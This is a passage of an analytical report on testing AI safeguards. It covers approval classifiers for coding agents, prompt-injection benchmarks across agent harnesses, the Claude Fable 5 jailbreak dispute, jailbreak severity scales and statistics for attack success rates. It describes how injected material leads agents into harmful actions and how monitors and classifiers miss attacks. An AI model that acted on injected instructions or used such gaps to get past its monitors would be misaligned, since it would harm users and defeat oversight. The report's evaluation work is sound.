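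Overlap is likely to be much stronger between layers that rely on the same evidence. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool damages the user's files. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approval system that reads only the request and command can't tell the two versions apart, because the text it receives is identical.

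With no approval system, the agent caused harm in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks. That fell to 62.7% with auto mode and to between 62.7% and 69.6% with three of the four other systems that judge text, but rose to 94.1% with the fourth. Combining several such systems would help little, because any that blocked the dangerous command would tend to block its safe twin as well. The researchers' system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approver what changed. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. The researchers designed these tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the size of the improvement will not carry over to ordinary work. They also did not test Caper against an attacker who adapts to it.

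Anthropic argues that auto mode's two defences against prompt injection "compound". The classifier never receives the content that the probe examines, so text that evades the probe cannot directly manipulate the classifier. This is a good reason to expect fewer attacks to defeat both, but some probably still will. The probe may miss an injected instruction that closely resembles the user's own task, and the classifier may treat the resulting action as authorised. Anthropic has not published how often both fail on the same attack.

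The agent and the classifier may share weaknesses too. At launch, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Ji and colleagues used as the agent. If an agent mistakes someone else's job for the user's and therefore judges an action reasonable, a classifier built on the same model may judge it reasonable too. No published test of auto mode isolates this effect.

### Substitute parts, versions and settings

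An end-to-end test describes the product people use only if the testers ran that product. Outsiders often run something slightly different.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program but used models from other companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, as the agent. They used SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly would cause a specific harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval system.

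The 14.8% measures Anthropic's rules and two-stage design running on a model Anthropic didn't choose. Claude models might do better or worse. The 19.7% isn't a clean baseline either, because the researchers measured it with different software around the agent. In their better-controlled comparison, they kept Claude Code and both models fixed and changed only the classifier, replacing auto mode's with Caper. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

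A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and controls what it may do with them. When Davidovich and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI's harness, Codex, to xAI's Grok Build, the share of coding tasks it completed fell from 71.9% to 34.5%. Moving Grok 4.5 from Grok Build to Codex lowered its share from 82.0% to 76.8%. These figures measure competence, not safety, but a harness that halves the share of tasks a model completes could also change how often it attempts something harmful.

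The same study shows that a seemingly harmless setting can determine which model a test measures. By default, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag, and Davidovich and colleagues kept this default because an organisation would use it. A component test would record a flagged request as blocked, while an end-to-end test would record what Opus 4.8 did with it.

Sharma and colleagues could not send actions directly to auto mode's classifier, so they used an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to get the agent to propose each action. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call.

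A likely reason is that the classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of consent. A team that tried only the second arrangement might have reported a miss rate of 100%, even though it had measured what auto mode does when a user asks for the action.

Even in the arrangement the researchers chose, the agent made only 3,150 of the 3,551 calls they asked for, and the other 401 never reached the classifier. If the agent mostly declined the blatant ones, the test left out some of the classifier's easiest cases and made it look worse than it is. The classifier also had less context than in normal use, because the researchers presented each call without the earlier steps of the task.

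Claude Code's starting mode has depended on both the version and the user's plan. Before version 2.1.283, two people on different plans could therefore have tested different safeguards, even if both tested "Claude Code with default settings".

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that Claude Code ignores auto mode when someone turns it on in a project's own settings file, and uses the built-in default instead. Testers who relied on that file could think they were measuring auto mode when the session was in another mode. After repeated blocks, auto mode normally hands control back to the user, but if no user is present, it ends the session. An automated test with no user therefore cannot measure what a person would have decided at that point.

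Software developers can reach most chatbots' underlying models through an interface meant for building other software, which may lack safeguards that the consumer product has. If a tester uses this interface to ask questions about how to vote and many of the answers are wrong, the chatbot's developer could fairly object that some of its safeguards may have been inactive.

The tester could answer the objection by also running the same questions through the consumer product. If the two error rates were similar, the choice of interface would explain little of the result.

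### Six coding agents under the same conditions

Swapping parts can help when comparing products. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave six coding agents the same model, GLM-5.2, so that any differences would come from the harnesses. It used 23 coding tasks with legitimate instructions and planted misleading material in the files, tools and services that the agent would encounter. Automatic checks recorded which of the attacker's aims were achieved and which of the user's requirements the agent met. The full study took 2,500 runs.

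One comparison concerned approval. In half of the runs, the harness approved everything automatically. In the other half, it sent its permission requests to a reviewer, which was the same Qwen model with the same instructions for all six products:

| Product | Attack success, with reviewer | Attack success, no reviewer | Requirements met, with reviewer | Requirements met, no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
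| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 100% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 86.7% | 60.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen Code | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 94.6% |

Attack success ranged from zero to 81.7% even with the agent's model, the reviewer and the tasks held constant. Testing the reviewer alone could not have predicted that range. Differences in coverage are a plausible cause, since the reviewer could judge only the actions for which each harness requested permission. Zhu and colleagues did not measure *u* for each product, so the results can't confirm this explanation.

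With the reviewer on, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot had low attack success rates but met far fewer of the user's requirements. Gemini CLI had a similarly low attack success rate and met almost as many requirements as it did without the reviewer.

None of these figures is a failure rate for the companies' own approval systems. The test did not use the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, so the Claude Code row does not describe that mode, and the Codex row does not describe OpenAI's automatic reviewer. The approval results come from only two tasks, which each product attempted ten times with the reviewer and ten times without. The percentages are based on individual checks, six per pair of runs, so they do not show the share of runs in which an attack succeeded.

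The researchers also switched other safeguards on and off. These are the totals for the products in which they could test both settings:

| Safeguard | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Change in requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 points |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | −1.5 points |
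| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | +5.2 points |
| Limits on which files the agent can change | 95.0% | 46.9% | +0.3 points |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | −20.0 points |

Each safeguard had its own set of tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the safeguards. The averages also hide large differences between products. Limits on file changes cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed it in Qwen Code. The average, 46.9%, is not close to any of the four results. A buyer who knows only that a product "restricts file access" therefore knows little about how well it resists these attacks.

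Users have to turn on many of these safeguards themselves. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 coding agents for ten types of security setting and confirmed 205 cases in which a product had one. In 109 of those, the user had to enable it. A test with default settings and a test with every safeguard enabled would therefore evaluate quite different configurations, even though evaluators could accurately report both results under the same product name.

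The last row of the table includes an extreme case in which the safeguard stopped attacks by stopping the product from working at all. When the researchers marked the project as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs, so its attack success rate fell from 73.3% to zero and the share of requirements it met fell from 100% to zero. Across the other four products, the safeguard cut the attack success rate from 75.8% to 50.4% without reducing the share of requirements met.

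## What counts as a safeguard failure

Two people can look at the same output and disagree about whether a safeguard failed. One may count any answer the safeguard should have blocked, while the other counts only answers that could help someone do harm. A dispute over this question and some of the facts kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

### Launch claims for Claude Fable 5

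Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing code that exploits them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block hacking requests and usually pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

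ITPro quoted Anthropic's announcement that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report, shows that those hours came from a public competition to attack Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. In about 100,000 attempts, participants found two jailbreaks, each effective for only one task. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic acknowledged that participants could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

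The UK AI Security Institute tested the final version of Fable 5's safeguards, and the system card reproduces its findings. The institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute was still testing at launch, and it warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

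"No universal jailbreak" and "a jailbreak within hours" were therefore both accurate descriptions of the evidence at launch.

Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8. Anthropic had designed the tasks to be realistic examples of offensive hacking, but it judged that the 5% did not indicate a significant weakness because some tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives the example of encrypting files on a remote server.

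Another result depends on how early a block must come to count as a success. In a test of exploit writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, which implies a miss rate of 0.7%. But the flags came after 27 turns on average, and an attacker might have learned something useful by then.

### The Amazon report and the export-control order

Within days of the launch, US officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit, according to Anthropic's later account.

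On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

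Anthropic disputed the order the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, Fable 5 had done routine defensive work.

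Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. She agreed that defenders need these capabilities but rejected Anthropic's label, writing, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She and Anthropic both thought the findings harmless, but only Anthropic counted them as a bypass of the safeguards.

Government officials described a much more serious problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said that officials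 gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

This part of the dispute concerns facts as well as definitions. Unlocking the model's full hacking abilities would be a serious safeguard failure by almost any standard. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that people could have obtained the outputs in the report elsewhere. It does not show what the same technique would have produced against a harder target, so it does not rule out such a failure. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe how it had checked. The officials' account in Fox Business included no example of an output that a weaker model could not match. On 26 June, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

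### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not show how well the classifier would stop a different one. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The user may still get the answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. So although the classifier now blocks this technique, an attacker may be able to learn almost as much from the product as before. This fallback makes sense if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do and weaker models cannot.

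Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, not a statement from CAISI. The summary does not cover the 99% figure, although Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* later said CAISI had verified it.

In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). His statement explains why he lifted the controls, but not whether the original finding had justified them.

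### Bypasses inside the safety margin

Anthropic's case rests on its "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort requests about cybersecurity:

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's intention for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
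| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. A classifier cannot perfectly separate low-risk requests from high-risk ones, so blocking some low-risk requests helps it catch more high-risk ones. As a result, legitimate users have some requests refused. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Cyber Daily's *Tall tales and code*. Security workers were affected more. SC Media quoted IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti complaining that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous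 tasks like reading a blog post".

A jailbreak that gets only an answer inside the margin is a safeguard failure if failure means any answer the classifier was set to block, but not if it means an answer that could help an attacker. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts get an answer, and 45 of those answers lie inside the margin while five are dangerous. The attack success rate is 5% by the first definition and 0.5% by the second, even if everyone agrees about all 1,000 outputs.

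The choice also affects the false positive rate. If requests inside the margin count as harmless, every one the classifier blocks is a false positive. If they count as harmful, those blocks are correct and every request that gets through is a miss. A developer could make both error rates look better by counting the blocks as correct and the bypasses as harmless. Anthropic does not do this, since it counts blocks inside the margin as false positives. Critics who count a bypass inside the margin as a failure should, by the same logic, count blocks there as correct.

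These bypasses should still be taken seriously because a technique that works inside the margin may work beyond it with more effort. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak began with single questions and reached parts of longer attacks two days later. But Anthropic widened the margin so that a partial bypass would not reach anything dangerous, and a recall for every such bypass would penalise developers for having a wide margin.

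The exploit code in Amazon's report fits this account less well than the vulnerabilities do. Anthropic lists finding vulnerabilities as low-risk when other models can find them too, but it lists exploit development as high-risk with no such exception. By that wording, the exploit code lay outside the margin. Anthropic could reply that the code adds no risk because every model it tested can write it. Its description of minor jailbreaks also includes some that get a model to comply with ambiguous requests beyond the margin.

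A separate claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shows how easily factual and definitional questions get mixed up. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. Anyone with the conversation records could check that. Anthropic dismissed the remaining examples because they contained only general information from public sources, but that is a reason to dismiss them only if a safeguard failure has to give an attacker something new.

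### A draft scale for severity

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a safeguard failed with five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

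Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
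- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The sum of the four scores determines the initial level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to use the jailbreak is.

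Assessors can raise the initial level, for instance if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. This prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away, although the developer still has plenty of discretion when scoring each axis.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the rating is CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases. (The rule against lowering a score applies within one assessment, so a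 later assessment can start from a different baseline.)

This is a sensible measure of the harm a jailbreak adds, but a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. A developer that reported only jailbreaks rated medium or above could report fewer over time without improving its classifier, because other tools had become as capable. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, many jailbreaks of the better-guarded model would also be rated less severe.

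The scale would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute either, but it would have identified the evidence needed to settle it, namely what the Amazon technique could get from Fable 5 that nobody could get elsewhere. If weaker models could do everything the technique made possible, as Anthropic argues, its capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. If the technique unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, as officials claimed, the rating would have been much higher.

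### Criticism and rival scales

The draft borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a software security newsletter, called the draft's four axes a solid foundation but warned against repeating organisations' mistakes with CVSS. Many organisations used its scores to decide what to fix first, although a basic CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-driven deadlines for federal agencies with a method that considers more of this context.

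Similarly, none of the CJS scale's four axes directly measures what the model can access, even though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

The newsletter also objected to companies owning the scale used to judge their own models. It favored giving the work to OWASP, a nonprofit that sets software security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation.

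In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the draft but object to developers grading the findings themselves. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and writes from experience that they "contest severity". Outside testers have the opposite incentive, so an independent assessor would be a useful check on both sides.

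CNAS proposed a different set of four axes for the US government to use. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth is depth, which has no separate axis in Anthropic's draft. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single question from those that last through a conversation or a long agent task. Depth would capture the UK AI Security Institute's progress on Fable 5 well, because the institute's jailbreak worked for single questions, partly for longer attacks, and not reliably for complete ones.

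In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style scale, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. Because the forum's members are AI developers, the objection to companies owning the scale used to rate their own models still applies.

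### When judges disagree about the same output

Experts can spend weeks arguing over a single report like Amazon's. A test with thousands of outputs needs a faster judge, usually another model, and that judge applies some definition of failure even if no one has written it down.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming to find out where their definitions came from. Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the matter to the model that did the judging, and 23 gave no definition at all. (Some papers combined approaches.)

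The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran two known attacks on two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 520 harmful requests from a public collection. Eight automated judges from the reviewed papers assessed the same 2,080 responses. One judge searched for phrases that signal a refusal, such as "I cannot", three were classifiers, and four were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

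One response shows why the evaluators disagreed. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. Two of the three classifiers flagged the story as violent. The third classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as a parody and therefore a failed attack.

On the weaker attack, two of the judges reversed which model looked more robust:

| Judge | Attack success, Llama-2 | Attack success, Llama-3 | More robust model |
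|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama-3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama-2 |

With the other six judges, the two models were within one percentage point of each other. After correction for multiple comparisons, only OpenAI Moderation's difference remained statistically significant, and it came mostly from mistakes. The classifier flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that human labelers had not marked as successes, and 32 of those were refusals. Its input is the response without the request, and refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons apparently triggered it.

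The HarmBench classifier's result is harder to call an error. It missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. HarmBench requires a response to be an unambiguous example of what the user requested, which is a stricter standard than the one used for the human labels.

The attack success rate depends on the scoring threshold, even with the same judge. One of the GPT-4o judges rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Some published papers count only the maximum score.

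Under all eight judges, the stronger attack's success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than the weaker one's. The judges also all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack, but the 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 responses that the human had labelled as successes. When few attacks succeed, judges can therefore disagree about most of the successes.

Wan and colleagues had one person label the responses using one written rule, so they do not treat these labels as the truth. The rule separates whether the model did what the user asked from whether the result could cause harm, which other judges tend to merge. For serious requests such as hacking, useful steps towards the goal counted as a success even if they would not fully work. For fake news, the response also had to be capable of causing harm.

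Fable 5's exploit demonstration would probably count as a successful attack under that rule, but it could rate zero on Anthropic's scale. None of the eight judges could have determined the capability gain, because it depends on what other tools can do and they read only the text they were given.

### How judge errors distort a low failure rate

Judges also misapply their own standards, and these mistakes matter most when safeguard failures are rare. If the true attack success rate is α, a judge that recognises a share *t* of successful attacks and counts a share *f* of failed attacks as successes will report a rate of *t* × α + *f* × (1 − α) on average, according to Chouldechova and colleagues' formula.

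Wan and colleagues' counts make it possible to put numbers into this formula, taking their human labels as correct. The search for refusal phrases recognised 41 of the 48 successes, so *t* is 85.4%. It also wrongly counted 27 of the 992 failed attacks, so *f* is 2.7%. For the HarmBench classifier, *t* is 56.3% (27 of 48) and *f* is 0.6% (6 of 992). If these error rates stayed the same for other systems, the judges would report:

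| True attack success rate | Reported by the phrase search | Reported by the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 4.6% (the actual test) | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 44.1% | 28.4% |

Suppose a developer improves a safeguard so that the true attack success rate falls from 4.6% to 0.5%, roughly a ninefold reduction. The rate measured by the phrase search would fall from 6.5% to 3.1%, a little more than half. Most of the remaining 3.1% would be failed attacks wrongly counted as successes. An outside tester using the phrase search could therefore report a rate six times the true one, even if the tester and the developer agreed on what counts as harm.

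When attacks often succeed, mistaking failed attacks for successes matters much less, because there are fewer failed attacks, and missing successes matters more. The HarmBench classifier's estimate is closer than the phrase search's when the true success rate is 0.5%, but far too low when it is 50%. A judge that suits a well-guarded product may therefore be a bad choice for an unguarded one. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, where the miss rate was 81.0%, a few disputed labels hardly changed the result.

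A tester who knows *t* and *f* can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Correcting for the phrase search's error rates reduces a reported 3.1% to about 0.5%. But when the reported rate is close to *f*, the correction is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If *f* were 2.2% instead of 2.7%, the corrected rate would be about 1.1%, more than double. The error rates may also differ between products. If a product replaced ordinary refusals with a notice containing none of the listed phrases, the phrase search would count every block as a successful attack.

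Reading every flagged response by hand is more reliable, and it takes little work when the rate is low. In this test, someone checking the phrase search's results would have read 68 responses and rejected 27, leaving 41 successes, or 3.9%. This is below the 4.6% in the human labels because checking flagged responses does not recover successes that were never flagged. Finding the other seven would have meant reading the remaining 972 responses.

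## Sample size, repeated attempts and results of zero

Even with a perfect judge, repeating a test on new cases of the same kind would give a somewhat different failure rate. A confidence interval shows how large that difference could be. If testers calculated a 95% interval after every such test, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Unless a source published its own intervals, those below use the Clopper-Pearson method, which works for small samples.

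### How much of the gap chance could explain

Anthropic's 17% miss rate, about nine misses in 52 cases, has an interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Ji and colleagues published an interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for their 81.0% rate, so the two intervals do not overlap. Newcombe's method, another standard one, gives an interval of 49 to 73 points for the difference between the rates. Chance could plausibly account for about 14 of the 64 points, and the rest needs another explanation.

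| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions missed, March | About 9 of 52 | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed, March | 57 of 1,000 | 4% to 7% |
| Employee tool calls blocked, March | About 40 of 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Unsafe actions missed, ambiguous requests | 115 of 142 | 74% to 87% |
| Safe actions blocked, ambiguous requests | 22 of 111 | 13% to 28% |
| Dangerous commands allowed by auto mode, August | 116 of 1,053 | 9% to 13% |
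| Dangerous commands approved by human testers, August | 910 of 1,053 | 84% to 88% |
| Rehberger's main prompt injection | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |

The count in the last row comes from Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are enough to show that the attack works repeatedly, but too few to narrow down its true success rate much. The count also covers only one attack, which Rehberger chose to publish, so it doesn't measure the share of all attacks that would work.

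These intervals account only for chance, not for how Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions, so the miss rate in everyday use could still be above 30%.

Nobody can calculate a confidence interval without a sample size. Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks behind Apollo Research's result, in which the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If there were 100 withheld attacks and the first version missed 12, about six verdicts would have improved after the fixes and two would have worsened. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, the split would be about 60 to 18, which chance would be very unlikely to produce.

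Even a large number of attempts can also produce very few successes. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, the final one would still do this well about 15% of the time.

### Repeated runs of the same cases

Anthropic reported that the first stage of auto mode's classifier missed 6.6% of 52 overeager actions, but no whole number of misses out of 52 rounds to 6.6%. If the figure is an average over several runs, there must have been at least seven, since 24 misses in 364 decisions (seven runs of 52) is the smallest total that fits. The 17% could also be an average rather than exactly nine misses out of 52.

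Averaging over runs reduces the effect of a classifier's inconsistency, but it adds no new cases. Seven runs of the same 52 cases are much less informative than one run of 364 different cases, because a classifier that misses a case once will probably miss it again.

Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction to tests of AI models. If *n* results fall into clusters of *m*, the effective number of independent results is roughly

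*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*],

where *ρ* measures how closely results within a cluster agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

A failure rate can differ depending on whether it counts prompts or responses. For a 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and reported that for four prompts the model gave at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur points out that the report does not give a rate for responses, which are what users receive. That rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses, depending on how many of the five responses to each of the four prompts were harmful.

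The unsafe actions in Ji and colleagues' study are also clustered. All 142 came from at most 127 sessions, and every session involved one of four tasks. For estimating how auto mode handles maintenance work in general, the sample size is, in a sense, four. Treating the four tasks' miss rates, which ranged from 53.1% to 92.9%, as random draws gives an average of 75% and an interval that starts at about 49%. This calculation is crude because the researchers did not choose the tasks at random, but even the interval's lower end is well above 30%.

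### Results of zero

When a test records no failures, the useful figure is the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

In the Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. For each model, the upper limit is 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent. But they consisted of ten tries at each of 72 scenarios. If the ten tries always had the same result, the test amounted to 72 trials:

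| Agreement between tries (*ρ*) | Effective number of trials | Upper limit on attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The middle rows are approximations, because the correction was not designed for results of zero. The zero provides no information about *ρ*, since every attempt had the same outcome.

Even the highest of these limits, 4.1%, is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's result against one of the same models, Opus 5. If his attack had a 4.1% chance of working on each run, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than 1 in 1,000. The attacks or the test conditions must have differed in a way that affected the success rate.

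A result of zero is also weak evidence that a safeguard works if attempts rarely succeed without it. With permission checks switched off, attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average across these models. An action monitor that stopped nothing would therefore still have produced a zero for a single model about half the time, and for all three about 14% of the time. To rule out a useless monitor at the usual 5% significance level, the testers would have needed about 3,300 independent attempts, all unsuccessful.

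The same test was far more informative about OpenAI's Codex. Attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with automatic review, so the review prevented about 69% of the successes. Codex did worse than Claude Code overall, but its weaker model let through enough attacks to measure the review's effect.

The system card for Opus 5 also reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper limit on the success rate is 2.3%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two results are compatible because the tests used different attacks and environments.

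### When an attacker can try again

A success rate after 15 attempts is not comparable with a rate for one. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Codex's 5.83% attack success rate would rise to about 45% over ten tries if every scenario were equally vulnerable, but would stay at 5.83% if attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest. The average alone doesn't show which is the case.

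Each of the 72 scenarios had ten attempts, so the 42 successes must have come from at least five scenarios and at most 42. Between 7% and 58% of the scenarios therefore had at least one success. Anthropic could give the exact figure by publishing the results for each scenario.

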